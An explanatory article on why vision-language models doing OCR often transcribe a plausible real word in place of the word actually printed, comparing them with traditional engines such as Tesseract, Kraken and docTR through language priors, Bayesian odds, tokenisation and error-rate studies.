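# Why vision-language models transcribe likely words instead of the words on the page

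## What changes when a language model reads the page?

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts an image of text into text that a computer can search, copy and edit. Older OCR programs recognise characters by their shapes, line by line. Many users have since moved to vision-language models (VLMs), which generate text about an image using the kind of language model behind chatbots. VLMs often make fewer mistakes, especially on damaged pages, but their mistakes look different. When an older program misreads a word, it tends to produce a string of odd characters, whereas a VLM often produces a real word that is not the one on the page.

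### The traditional engine

Tesseract is probably the best-known traditional engine. Hewlett-Packard developed it between 1984 and 1994 and released the code in 2005. Its lead developer, Ray Smith, describes how it works in *An Overview of the Tesseract OCR Engine* (2007). The program traces the outline of every connected piece of ink in a black-and-white image. It sorts these shapes into lines of text, fits a baseline under each line, and splits the line into words at the gaps. A classifier then compares each shape with stored prototypes of letters and digits and returns a distance for each likely match, with a smaller distance meaning a better fit. When a word scores badly, Tesseract cuts its worst shape in two to separate letters that may have run together, or joins fragments that may belong to one broken letter. It then scores the result again. Words that score well become training examples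 for a second classifier, which adapts to the document's fonts, and a second pass over the page retries the words that failed.

Cutting a word into letters before recognising them causes errors where letters touch. Newer engines, including Tesseract from version 4 on, avoid this by using a neural network that processes a whole line of text. In *Implicit Language Model in LSTM for OCR*, Sabir, Rawls and Natarajan (2018) used a typical design. They scaled each line to a height of 30 pixels and fed it to the network in frames two pixels wide. The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type that carries information along a sequence. At each frame, it scored every character in a fixed alphabet and one extra symbol, the blank, which means "no new character here".

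A letter is wider than a frame, so the raw output repeats letters. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a method that Graves and colleagues published in 2006, cleans up the output by merging every run of the same symbol and then deleting the blanks. With a hyphen for the blank, ten frames whose best symbols are `tt-oo-o-ll` become `t-o-o-l` and then "tool". Without the blank between the two o's, the result would be "tol". CTC also simplifies training, because people need to supply only the text of each line, not the position of each letter.

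The simplest form of decoding, which *Revisiting N-Gram Models* (Tarride and Kermorvant, 2024) calls greedy, takes the highest-scoring symbol at each frame and does nothing else. Each character in the output can therefore be traced to a particular stretch of the line, and a line cannot yield more characters than it has frames.

### The vision-language model

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a typical VLM: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder commonly cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers that also includes information from the surrounding patches. The connector maps these vectors into the numerical space in which the language model represents text, and in many models it merges neighbouring vectors to save computation. The language model receives the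 result as a sequence of vision tokens. For example, a scan of 1,600 by 2,240 pixels, cut into 16-pixel squares, gives 14,000 patches, and a model that merges every two-by-two block passes on 3,500 vision tokens. None of these tokens is a character, and the system does not have to identify any mark as a particular letter, such as "c", before it produces its output.

The language model, or decoder, then writes the transcription one text token at a time. A text token is a piece of text from a fixed vocabulary, often a whole common word or a fragment of a rare one. Tarride and Kermorvant give the example of "numerically", which one vocabulary splits into "numer", "ic" and "ally". At each step, the decoder computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the vision tokens, the user's instruction and the text written so far. The program picks a token, appends it to the text, and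 repeats the calculation until the decoder produces a special token that marks the end.

This design lets the decoder produce a common word in a single step, without spelling it, so at that step it chooses between whole words as much as between letters. The design also doesn't tie the output to positions on the page. A CTC recogniser runs out of frames at the end of the line, whereas a decoder stops only when it predicts a stop. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) reports failures of this kind, in which VLMs skipped whole regions of a page or fell into endless repetition, often at long rows of dots.

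### Counting mistakes

The standard measures of OCR quality are the character error rate (CER) and the word error rate (WER). Both compare the output with a correct reference text and find the smallest set of edits that turns one into the other:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and *N* is the length of the reference. The units are characters for CER, usually including spaces, and words for WER. Insertions can push either rate above 100%.

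In a forum thread titled *Trying to understand custom dictionaries*, a Tesseract user posted the engine's output for a test image about programming. The image evidently contained the words "You can create local variables" (five words, 30 characters), but Tesseract wrote "ereate" instead of "create". The second row below is an invented misreading of the same word, in the style of a VLM.

| Output | Character edits | CER | WER |
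|---|---|---|---|
| You can ereate local variables | 1 | 1/30 = 3.3% | 1/5 = 20% |
| You can delete local variables | 4 | 4/30 = 13.3% | 1/5 = 20% |

Neither WER nor CER measures how believable an error is. WER treats "ereate" and "delete" as equally bad, although a spelling checker flags "ereate" and any English speaker can correct it, while "delete" passes the checker and reverses the instruction. CER does penalise "delete" more heavily, but only because it shares few letters with "create". Writing "now" for "not" would count as one wrong character, the same as "ereate".

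Actual VLM errors can read just as smoothly. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026) compares the mistakes of TrOCR, a recogniser built only for OCR, with those of Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose VLM. Both were trained on single lines of eighteenth-century print. The books use a long s that looks like an f, so "summoned" appears as "fummoned", which TrOCR transcribed as "fummened". Qwen transcribed "rigorously enforced" as "merely enforced". Another line began with "tarded", apparently the end of a word broken across two lines, and Qwen wrote "seemed". The difference between the models is only a tendency, since both also produced plenty of errors that were real words.

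### Older engines had language models too

The usual explanation for the difference is the language prior, which is the probability a model assigns to a piece of text before it takes the image into account. Without seeing the page, an English speaker would guess "according to the law" rather than "according to the lew", and a model trained on enough text also assigns the first phrase a higher probability. General-purpose VLMs have strong priors because their language models have already learned to predict text from enormous amounts of it.

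Older OCR systems used language models too. By 2011, when Smith published *Limits on the Application of Frequency-based Language Models to OCR*, they had used word lists and character n-grams for two decades. An n-gram model is a table of which sequences are common in a language; it estimates the next character or word from the few before it. For example, *N-Gram Language Models for Document Image Decoding* (Kopec, Said and Popat, 2002) describes a method that first generates candidate readings with a very weak language model and then rescores them with character n-grams. Lee and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that traditional systems transcribe character by character and have no language model that could override the image. Their account is still close to how the engines behave. When they scrambled letters inside words, neither Tesseract nor docTR, another traditional engine, turned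 a single scrambled word back into the original.

For each way of dividing a word into characters, the version of Tesseract that Smith described in 2007 finds the best-fitting frequent word, dictionary word and number, a few other candidates, and the classifier's top choice. It multiplies each candidate's distance from the ink by a constant for that type of candidate, then chooses the candidate with the smallest product. A dictionary word can therefore beat a string that fits the ink slightly better. During development, this method once led Tesseract to read 8½” as "oven", the same kind of error that a VLM makes when it replaces the marks on the page with a likely word.

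The first change is that the language model can no longer be separated from the rest of the system. In older systems it is a separate component that users can adjust. ABBYY's *working with dictionaries*, a documentation page for a commercial engine, describes a weight for each dictionary, set to 100 percent by default. The Tesseract manual shows how to switch off the built-in word lists with two lines in a settings file. Zdenko (2023), writing on the Tesseract forum, says this was always the advice for serial numbers and other non-words, but had never heard of anyone measuring the dictionary's effect on the newer neural engine.

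Developers had good reason to limit the language model's influence. Smith (2011) simulated the trade-off using word counts from Google Books. When the classifier got 2% of characters wrong, a model of word frequencies cut the share of wrong words from 9.1% to 5.0%. When the classifier got only 0.2% wrong, the same kind of model cut that share from 0.91% to 0.73%. The better the classifier, the more often the language model overwrites a rare word that was already correct. Smith then added a rule against changing any word that is already in the dictionary. At the lower character error rate, and with two words of context, the rule reduced the best result from 0.43% to 0.16% of words wrong. A VLM has no obvious place for such a rule, since one network computes one probability from the image and text together.

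Tarride and Kermorvant found a similar balance in handwriting. They attached n-gram models to PyLaia, a CTC recogniser, and tried weights from 0, which turns the language model off, to 5. A character model with a weight of 1.5 lowered the CER on old Norwegian letters from 9.72% to 8.23%. But on English handwriting, a word-level model raised the CER from 8.44% to 12.02%.

Even so, a recogniser's knowledge of language may be only partly separable from its knowledge of letter shapes. Sabir and colleagues trained their LSTM on sentences from two novels, with no language model attached. They then tested it on sentences from *Wuthering Heights*, in fonts absent from its training data, and on the same sentences with the letters in random order. A recogniser that used shapes alone should have done equally well on both. Instead, scrambling the letters raised the character error rate from 0.5% to 2.9%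 in Arial Narrow, from 7.2% to 8.6% in Times, and from 2.4% to 2.6% in bold Comic. The network had learned which letters tend to follow which, and that knowledge was stored in the same weights as its knowledge of shapes, with no separate setting to control its influence.

However, in a further test on letter sequences of increasing length, the benefit of context levelled off at about five characters. A VLM's decoder conditions each token on everything it has written so far, up to a full page, and also draws on what it learned from a large part of the written record. Its prior therefore covers whole sentences instead of a few letters, and this second change is probably the more important one.

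### From single lines to whole pages

The change came in stages. TrOCR, which Li and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in September 2021, replaced the CTC step with a pretrained text decoder but still processed one line at a time. It falls between the two designs because it generates tokens like a VLM but is trained to match images of text to exact transcriptions. Nougat, which Blecher and colleagues at Meta introduced in August 2023, converted whole pages of scientific papers into marked-up text, including formulas. By then, general-purpose VLMs such as GPT-4V were arriving, and users could upload a page and ask for the text.

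Models trained mainly to transcribe documents followed, with olmOCR, DeepSeek-OCR and HunyuanOCR released in 2025 and PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, GLM-OCR, Qianfan-OCR and MinerU2.5-Pro in the first four months of 2026. General-purpose models also kept improving, and they sometimes match or beat the specialists.

In 2026, Gardella and colleagues compared many of these systems on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's dictatorship, mostly typewritten reports that survive as harsh black-and-white scans of microfilm. Qwen 3.6, a general-purpose VLM, had the lowest median CER at 1.72%, less than a third of the 5.74% for docTR, the best traditional engine. The mean CERs were much closer, at 8.87% for the best VLM and 10.23% for docTR, because VLMs that were almost perfect on most pages failed badly on a few.

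## Why would a decoder write a likely word instead of the letters shown?

A decoder writes the text that its network scores as most probable, given the page. A string can score high because it fits the marks on the page, because it is common in written language, or both. A common enough word can therefore score higher than a string that fits the marks better.

### Splitting the probability in two

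Let *i* be the image and *t* a possible transcription made up of the tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₘ. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, write the probability that a VLM gives to the whole text as a product with one factor per token:

$$P(t \mid i) = \prod_{k=1}^{m} P(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}, i)$$

Each factor is the probability of the next token, given the image and the text written so far. Leaving out the image gives *P*(*t*), the language prior. Bayes' rule connects the two:

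$$P(t \mid i) = \frac{P(i \mid t)\,P(t)}{P(i)}$$

The term *P*(*i* | *t*) is the image likelihood. It measures how well the image fits the text, or more exactly, how often a page with that text on it would look like this one. *P*(*i*) is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when we compare two strings *a* and *b*:

$$\frac{P(a \mid i)}{P(b \mid i)} = \frac{P(i \mid a)}{P(i \mid b)} \times \frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

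A VLM computes only the left-hand side. No part of the network outputs the image likelihood or the prior, so the split models the VLM's behaviour, not its internal workings.

Researchers can still estimate the prior by withholding the image. Lin and colleagues, who studied models that match captions to photographs, replaced the photographs with random noise. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) removed the image. For each output token, they subtracted the log-probability without the image from the log-probability with it. This difference, which they call image gain, is large when the token depended on the page and near zero when the model would have written it anyway.

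### A worked example

Lee and colleagues mention the typo "prbolem", which a VLM will often transcribe as "problem". Suppose that the prior favours "problem" by 10,000 to 1 and that the image favours "prbolem" by 1,000 to 1. (These numbers are invented.) Then:

$$\frac{P(\text{problem} \mid i)}{P(\text{prbolem} \mid i)} = \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{10{,}000}{1} = 10$$

The wrong word, "problem", is 10 times as probable as the right one, even though the image clearly fits the right one better. If these are the only two candidates, "problem" has a probability of 91%. A program that always picks the most probable string will write "problem" every time it processes such marks, not 91% of the time.

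Now suppose the image is sharper. The two strings differ only in their third and fourth letters, so if each letter counts as separate evidence, odds of 1,000 to 1 amount to about 32 to 1 per letter.

| Odds for each printed letter | Odds for "prbolem" from the image | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | "problem" wins 10 to 1 |
| 100 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 | tie |
| 316 to 1 | 100,000 to 1 | "prbolem" wins 10 to 1 |

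"The image" here means the information that the decoder can use, which may be much less than a person can see. Crisp print can still be weak evidence if the encoder loses the order of the letters. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR on pages of random letters, where knowing which English words are likely doesn't help. Its precision was 19.8% at the setting with the fewest vision tokens, 42.1% at the next and 61.7% at the setting with the most.

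For the prior to override the letters on the page, a likely word must also resemble them. Lee and colleagues highlighted one word in each of 500 documents and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model wrote the original word 4.9% of the time when they had scrambled its inner letters, and never when they had replaced every letter at random. "Xkpmewqi" is about as improbable as "sdanartd", but "standard" fits "xkpmewqi" so poorly that no realistic prior could make the model choose it.

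We can't use the calculation to predict which misspellings a model will keep. Gardella and colleagues found that Qwen 3.6 corrected the Spanish misspelling "avejas" but kept "permamentes", although the correct "permanentes" differs from it by only one stroke of one letter. We can choose odds afterwards that fit both results, so we can test the account only by estimating the prior and the visual evidence separately.

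### Why this usually works

Suppose a decoder reads 10,001 printed words, of which 10,000 are "problem" and one is "prbolem". The typo always produces the ambiguous marks in the example, while "problem" produces them once in a thousand times, perhaps because of a smudge. The decoder will encounter these marks about 11 times, and in ten of those cases the page says "problem". Writing "problem" every time gets ten words right and one wrong, while copying the apparent letters gets only one right. If the decoder has only the marks to go on, no rule does better on average than writing "problem".

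In a collection of spelling exercises with 5,000 copies of each string, the ambiguous marks come from the typo 5,000 times and from the correct word five times. If the decoder keeps writing "problem" for these marks, it will be wrong 99.9% of the time. Its vision is as good as before, but its prior no longer matches the text.

Lin and colleagues give the correction for such a mismatch:

$$P_{\text{new}}(t \mid i) \propto P_{\text{train}}(t \mid i) \times \frac{P_{\text{new}}(t)}{P_{\text{train}}(t)}$$

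The correction assumes that a given text looks the same in both collections and differs only in frequency. For the spelling exercises, it turns odds of 10 to 1 for "problem" into odds of 1,000 to 1 for "prbolem". But applying it requires the frequency of each string in the new collection, which someone uploading a single page is unlikely to supply.

Caption tests show that a prior for likely wording can help in one setting and hurt in another. In some tests the wrong captions were gibberish, such as "a white duck the its wings while in water spreads", and a language model could often pick out the right caption without seeing the photograph. In others the wrong captions were natural sentences. For a photograph of people posing in a kitchen, the prior gave a slightly higher probability to the caption that said they were cooking.

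Replacing the letters shown with a likely word is probably often rational, but how well it works depends on the probabilities that the model has learned. Lin and colleagues found that reducing the language prior's influence could improve accuracy even on the data used to train their models, which suggests that those models relied on language more than their own training data justified. Transcription models may or may not do the same, depending partly on their training objectives.

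The prior also reflects the training text, which may differ from the document being transcribed. In the Uruguayan archive that Gardella and colleagues studied, the OCR system Surya often transcribed unclear Spanish words as English ones.

Not everyone agrees on the right output, either. *State-Conditioned Visual Evidence Retrieval for Fine-Grained Perception in Document Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls it an open question whether a model should correct spelling errors or reproduce them. Corrected words may be more useful in a search index, but someone studying the history of spelling needs the original errors.

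### The adjustable weight in older systems

Potanin, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Digital Peter*, show how the adjustable weight of an older system works. They built a dataset of 9,694 handwritten lines by Peter the Great and held a competition to transcribe them. One of the successful methods chose the character string *c* with the highest value of:

$$Q(c) = \log P(c \mid x) + \alpha \log P_{\text{lm}}(c) + \beta\,|c|$$

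Here *x* is the image of the line, the first term is the recogniser's score, and *P*ₗₘ is the probability from a language model that uses sequences of six characters. The weight α sets the language model's influence. The last term multiplies the number of characters, |*c*|, by a constant β. A positive β raises the scores of longer strings, which offsets the language model's bias toward short ones, although Potanin and colleagues call β a penalty.

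They found α = 0.8 and β = 2.0 worked well. Adding the language model cut the character error rate of their best recogniser from 5.7% to 3.7% and raised the share of perfect lines from 33.1% to 50.1%. They avoided a fixed word list because, when they split the training text as a trial, more than 20% of the words in the held-out part did not appear in the rest.

The same formula applies to "prbolem", and β makes no difference because "prbolem" and "problem" have the same length. Suppose the recogniser gives the typo 1,000 times the probability of the real word, and the language model gives the real word 10,000 times the probability of the typo. In powers of ten, the typo leads by 3 from the recogniser and the real word leads by 4α from the language model, so the typo scores higher whenever α is below 0.75. The score ratio is about 1.6 to 1 for "problem" at α = 0.8 and 10 to 1 for "prbolem"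 at α = 0.5.

The best weight depends on the type of language model. Tarride and Kermorvant got their best results with a weight of 1.5 for models of characters or word fragments and 0.5 for models of whole words.

A VLM has no α to lower, but Lin and colleagues show how to get similar control by dividing the VLM's probability by the prior raised to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 leaves the prior at full strength, and a power of 1 removes it. Removing it completely tends to overrate rare text. If a faint "problem" happens to look twice as much like "prohlem" as like "problem", a system without a prior writes "prohlem".

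Giving the language model more weight has the opposite drawback. Zhang (2026), in *Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?*, tested programs that read single words in photographs, such as those on signs. One of them, PARSeq, read the misspelled "VEICHLES" as "VEHICLES". When Zhang rescored PARSeq's five best candidates with a small language model, at a weight of 0.2, overall accuracy rose from 95.7% to 96.5%. Accuracy on rare words with rare letter combinations went from 85.2% to 86.1%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

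### Common words can be single tokens

The Bayesian account treats strings as wholes, but a decoder builds them from tokens. "Problem" may be a single token, whereas the decoder might have to write "prbolem" as "pr", then "bo", then "lem". (The exact division depends on the vocabulary.)

At the first step, the decoder may choose "pr" or the complete word "problem". Even if it chooses "pr", it can still produce the familiar spelling, because "pr", "ob" and "lem" also make "problem". To reproduce the misspelling, it has to choose the odd printed fragment at every step. If it has a 90% chance of doing so each time, it will get three steps in a row right 73% of the time.

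A perfect model would give "prbolem" the same total probability however it was split into tokens. But the resulting sequence of tokens rarely or never appears in a real model's training data, so the model's probabilities for it are likely to be less reliable.

Whole-word tokens also hide spelling from the model. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained one family of language models on ordinary tokens and another on single bytes, which are single characters in English text, then asked both to swap letters in a string. The largest token-based model, with 3 billion parameters, succeeded on 18% of real words but 89.5% of random strings. The byte model of the same size scored 100% on both. This is probably because a token-based model receives random strings in small pieces, but often receives a real word as one unit whose letters it must have memorised. A decoder that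 doesn't reliably know how "problem" is spelled would have trouble noticing that two of its letters are swapped on the page.

Wang and colleagues also attached the same vision encoder to both families. At 3 billion parameters, the byte model scored 42.4% on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, and the token-based model scored 34.7%. That fits the idea that tokens make reading harder, but it's indirect evidence about why models replace the words shown with likely ones, because OCRBench mixes several tasks. The byte models also used more computation for the same text and a different training recipe. On DocVQA, which asks questions about documents, the gap was only 1.4 points.

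There is also evidence that needing more tokens for a word doesn't by itself make a model more likely to slip. In the highlighted-word test, Qwen3-VL-4B restored 7.6% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, 3.2% of those with seven, and none of the 138 with eight or more. Long scrambled words presumably need more tokens, so if each token added a chance to slip, the model should have restored them more often.

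The Bayesian account explains this better. At 32 to 1 per letter, two displaced letters give odds of 1,000 to 1 against the real word, and six give a billion to 1. Unless the prior odds for the real word grow just as fast, the combined odds favour the printed letters. Tokenisation may still make rewriting easier, but it can't be necessary, since the recogniser that Sabir and colleagues tested used context while predicting single characters.

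### Each token changes the odds for the next

*Hawkeye* (2026) describes conventional systems as decoding each region of text in isolation. If they use context at all, they usually add it afterwards, by passing the finished text to a language model that doesn't see the image. In a VLM, by contrast, each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next one.

Suppose a page reads "county clerk", with the end of the second word smudged. After "county", the prior favours "clerk". But if the decoder has misread the first word as "country", "club" becomes much more likely, and the smudged letters may not be clear enough to rule it out. If the decoder then writes "country club", the second error makes the first look right. Ordinary decoding doesn't go back to revise a token. The method in *Digital Peter*, by contrast, kept up to about 100 partial transcriptions at once, so another transcription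 could still overtake the one that ranked first early on.

A model can replace even a correctly spelled word with one that better fits the context. Liang and colleagues altered a sentence about articles "already published" elsewhere so that it ended "it won't all be rebound here". DeepSeek-OCR replaced "rebound" with "rebroadcast", which better suits a sentence about publishing. In another version, that word was "eepetadr", a scramble of the original "repeated", and the model wrote "expected", which fits after "be".

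Errors also spread to unaltered words. When Lee and colleagues scrambled about 7% of the words on each page, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the remaining words was 2.93%, compared with 0.40% on clean pages. Conditioning on earlier output would explain this, but the experiment doesn't show whether the decoder was misled by words it got wrong, scrambled words it copied correctly, or both. In extreme cases, the decoder gets stuck in a loop, where each repetition of a word makes the next more likely. Karamolegkou and colleagues saw such loops in VLMs but never in the two traditional engines they tested.

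Zhang goes further and attributes the failures on rare words mainly to decoders that condition on their own output. The best support is a comparison of PARSeq with SVTRv2, a recogniser that uses CTC, the frame-by-frame method of older engines. On 474 images of rare words with rare letter combinations, SVTRv2 scored 87.8% and PARSeq 85.2%. But the two programs differ in more than their decoders, and CRNN, an older CTC recogniser, lost more accuracy on these words than any of the other eight specialised programs in the study. SVTRv2 also misread "VEICHLES" as "VEHICLES".

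## How do the errors differ from those of older OCR engines?

The few pages where VLMs failed badly have a large effect on the averages for the 175 Uruguayan archive pages that Gardella and colleagues used.

### Typical pages and failed pages

| System | Median CER | Mean CER | Median WER | Mean WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | 1.72% | 11.17% | 5.01% | 15.12% |
| Qwen 3.6, ordinary mode | 2.01% | 9.19% | 5.54% | 18.58% |
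| docTR | 5.74% | 10.23% | 25.15% | 31.43% |
| Tesseract | 11.86% | 20.92% | 29.63% | 41.21% |

(In reasoning mode, the model writes out intermediate steps before it gives its answer.)

The median is the error rate of the middle page when the pages are ranked by error rate, so unlike the mean, it doesn't depend on how bad the worst pages are. Suppose a model gets 3% of the characters wrong on 160 pages and returns nothing for the other 15, which gives each a CER of 100%. Its median CER is 3%, but its mean is 11.3%. Repetition loops raise the mean even more, because a single page with ten times its length in added repeated text raises the mean over 175 pages by 5.7 points.

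docTR, a traditional engine, had a lower mean CER than nine of the 14 VLM entries in Gardella and colleagues' comparison, including Qwen in reasoning mode, and a lower median CER than two of them. Their conclusion that VLMs consistently outperform traditional systems is therefore too strong. The VLMs did better on whole words, and only two had a higher mean WER than docTR. An engine that makes one-letter errors in many words scores badly on WER. An archive that can spot the failed pages and process them again would probably still do better with Qwen than with docTR.

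*When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?* (Farazi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap on 200 handwritten Arabic school essays. Qwen2.5-VL had a median CER of 55.8%, against 77.4% for Tesseract. But over all the essays together, Qwen's CER was 199.0% and Tesseract's was 76.3%. Qwen exceeded 200% on 28% of the pages, mostly because of loops, and Tesseract never did. When the researchers reran the 56 failed pages with a rule against repeating any sequence of four tokens, 51 recovered, and Qwen's overall CER fell to 66.6%. Much of the gap therefore came from a decoding setting rather than from how well the model read the handwriting.

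A CER above 100% isn't unique to VLMs, either. *METATR* (Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant, 2026) tested systems on 453 images in 29 languages. On ten pages of Chinese handwriting, the VLM LightOnOCR-2 had a CER of 806.0%, and PeroOCR, a specialised engine for historical and handwritten documents, had a CER of 179.1%.

### Training can matter more than the type of system

Karamolegkou and colleagues compared five VLMs with two traditional engines on 90 pages of Ancient Greek editions and 3,197 lines from printed Arabic books. They used Tesseract with its standard Greek and Arabic models, and Kraken, an engine for humanities research, with models trained on similar editions.

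A system's error rate alone doesn't show whether it is a VLM or an older OCR engine. Kraken tied with LightOnOCR for the lowest median CER in Greek, at 4.1%, and made fewer word errors (11.7% against 17.8%). In Arabic, Kraken's median CER was 3.1%, while the VLMs ranged from 10.5% to 20.8%. Tesseract's CER was 7.5% in Greek, higher than four of the five VLMs, and 24.6% in Arabic, higher than all of them.

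The older engines also differ from each other in how widely their errors spread. Kraken transcribed 53.4% of the Greek lines perfectly, compared with 27.3% for the best VLM, but Tesseract got only 21.2% right. In Arabic, Tesseract's 3.2% was lower than any VLM's score. Kraken's lead on the Greek lines seems to come from training on similar books.

Some failures did occur only in VLMs. Besides the loops, LightOnOCR inserted formatting code, such as HTML tags, on 6.7% of the Greek pages, and all five VLMs sometimes wrote Latin letters inside Arabic lines (up to 2.7% of lines). Neither Kraken nor Tesseract did any of this. The evidence is good because the researchers searched every system's raw output for these failures, but such errors are also easy to notice.

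VLMs may also add small marks that are harder to spot. Arabic writers usually leave out the marks for short vowels, and readers supply them from knowledge of the language. When Farazi and colleagues included these marks in scoring a set of handwritten manuscripts, Tesseract's CER rose by 0.4 points and Qwen2.5-VL's by 16.3. They attribute Tesseract's small rise to its rarely writing the marks. But omitting a mark that is in the reference also counts as an error, so the references must contain few of them. Most of Qwen's extra errors are therefore probably vowel marks that it added, although some may be marks on the page that the human transcribers skipped.

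### How often is the wrong word a real word?

Researchers distinguished non-word errors from real-word errors long before VLMs. *Survey of Post-OCR Processing Approaches* (Nguyen, Jatowt and colleagues, 2021) defines a non-word error as an output that isn't in the dictionary, and a real-word error as a dictionary word that isn't the word on the page. If VLMs favour likely text, more of their errors should be real-word errors.

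Vesalainen and colleagues tested their trained versions of TrOCR and Qwen2.5-VL on about 10,000 lines from books that neither had seen in training. Qwen was more accurate, with a character error rate (CER) of 0.60% against TrOCR's 1.05% and a word error rate of 2.48% against 3.89%. Its lead was larger on black-and-white scans (0.77% against 1.46% CER) than on colour ones (0.50% against 0.82%).

The results on real-word errors were less clear. Vesalainen and colleagues report at one point that Qwen had the higher share of these errors, but they conclude in their discussion that the shares don't clearly distinguish the two models. Their word list may be part of the reason, because it includes the many variant spellings found in eighteenth-century books, which makes any misreading more likely to match a listed word.

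A higher share of real-word errors also doesn't have to mean more of them, because Qwen got about a third fewer words wrong than TrOCR. If half of TrOCR's wrong words were real words, about 79% of Qwen's would have to be real words for the counts to match.

For Greek and Arabic, Karamolegkou and colleagues took the words that each system had misread, ignoring differences in accents and vowel marks, and checked what share of the outputs were attested, meaning they appeared in a list of known words. The last column below multiplies each Arabic share by the number of misread words.

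| System | Attested, Greek | Attested, Arabic | Attested wrong words, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | 17.1% | 21.9% | about 760 |
| Tesseract | 21.2% | 34.3% | about 3,680 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | 16.3% | 40.6% | about 3,720 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 24.2% | 44.1% | about 4,840 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 24.7% | 40.3% | about 4,340 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.2% | 49.9% | about 3,780 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 32.2% | 50.4% | about 3,640 |

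Together, the five VLMs had an attested share of 27.2% in Greek and 44.5% in Arabic, higher than either traditional engine's. Each VLM also exceeded both engines individually, except LightOnOCR in Greek, which was slightly below Kraken. The systems ranked in the same order on the 946 Arabic words that all of them misread, so the Arabic ranking isn't just due to some systems misreading words that are easier to turn into other words.

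In Arabic, Tesseract made many more mistakes than olmOCR, but a smaller share of them were attested words, so the two produced about the same number of attested wrong words. Correcting every unknown word would therefore leave a similar number of hidden errors in each transcription.

### Comparing real-word errors with chance

Some misreadings produce a real word by accident. If an engine gets one letter of "cat" wrong, it may well produce "cut", "car" or "eat", whereas a random change to "strategically" almost never gives another word. We need to know how many real words to expect by chance before we can tell whether VLMs produce more.

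Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, estimated how often misread words come out as real words. They ran seven systems on 25 datasets in 16 languages and reconstructed what each system had written for each word it misread. They counted the result as a real word if it appeared at least twice in the correct transcriptions for that language. For comparison, they altered each misread word at random 20 times, with the same number of substituted, inserted and deleted letters, choosing new letters according to how common they are in the language. The table gives the results for printed text, grouped into four general-purpose VLMs and two traditional engines, EasyOCR and PP-OCRv5.

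| Language | VLMs | VLMs, by chance | Traditional | Traditional, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| French | 30% | 4% | 7% | 9% |
| Spanish | 29% | 2% | 11% | 10% |
| Vietnamese | 87% | 18% | 25% | 20% |
| Urdu | 55% | 12% | 46% | 47% |
| English | 14% | 5% | 18% | 22% |

In German, a VLM's misreading was ten times as likely to be a real word as a random change of the same size. The traditional engines' misreadings in every language were real words about as often as random changes were. In a typical pair of errors from Nguyen and Zang, EasyOCR misread "by" as "bv", and a VLM misread "had" as "has".

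English is harder to interpret because the traditional engines had the larger share of real-word errors. Their share was slightly below their chance rate, however, while the VLMs' share was nearly three times theirs. The chance rates differ because each depends on which words a system misread and how many letters it got wrong. The traditional engines probably made more one-letter errors in short words, where changing a letter easily produces another word. Different chance rates may also have hidden a difference between TrOCR and Qwen, because Vesalainen and colleagues compared shares without estimating those rates.

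The baseline is rough because the simulation ignores letter shape, while real engines tend to confuse letters that look alike. Still, if shape made a big difference, the traditional engines should have been far from the baseline too, and they were always within ten points of it. The VLMs' wrong words were real words more often than chance would predict in every language and type of text that Nguyen and Zang could test, including handwriting, except for Hindi text in photographs, where the difference was too small to be sure of. This excess of real words is the best-supported difference between the wrong words VLMs produce and those older engines produce.

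It's less clear whether training a VLM specifically for OCR reduces the excess. In German, French, Spanish and Vietnamese, the OCR-specialised Qianfan-OCR had a share of real-word errors between those of the traditional engines and the general-purpose VLMs. LightOnOCR's low share in Greek also suggests that specialised training helps. But olmOCR-2, another specialised model, had the highest share of any system in Arabic and tied for the highest in Greek.

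### Which model makes longer runs of errors?

Vesalainen and colleagues found that TrOCR's mistakes more often spread to the neighbouring text, as when it turned "—; lords of, see Lords." into "—jects of, see hards." Qwen's were more often confined to a word or two, such as "revolted" for "revolting". We might expect longer runs of errors from Qwen, because it has the stronger language prior and one wrong token can lead a decoder to the next.

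TrOCR also generates text one token at a time, so this mechanism alone can't explain the difference. Qwen's stronger language model may help it return to sensible text after a mistake. TrOCR may also have received worse images, because it resizes every line to a fixed shape, which can squash long lines, while Qwen keeps their proportions.

In the researchers' own figures, TrOCR's WER fell from 15.28% on short lines to 3.61% on long ones, and Qwen's fell from 9.19% to 2.29%. These figures don't fit their claim that TrOCR deteriorates more steeply as lines get longer. The longer runs of errors may be real, but neither model is a traditional engine, so the result doesn't show how far errors spread in Tesseract or Kraken.

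### Differences known mainly from examples

The most striking VLM errors replace a whole word with one that looks quite different. Besides turning "rigorously" into "merely", Qwen2.5-VL transcribed "Groans of the Britains" as "Gentleman of the Britains" and "ward to assert" as "used to assert". Vesalainen and colleagues present these as representative examples but don't count them. In their data, such errors seem to be a minority, since 82.0% of Qwen's errors were one or two character edits from the correct text, compared with 77.5% of TrOCR's. TrOCR made such errors too, misreading "his inequality to fulfil" as "his incapable to fulfil".

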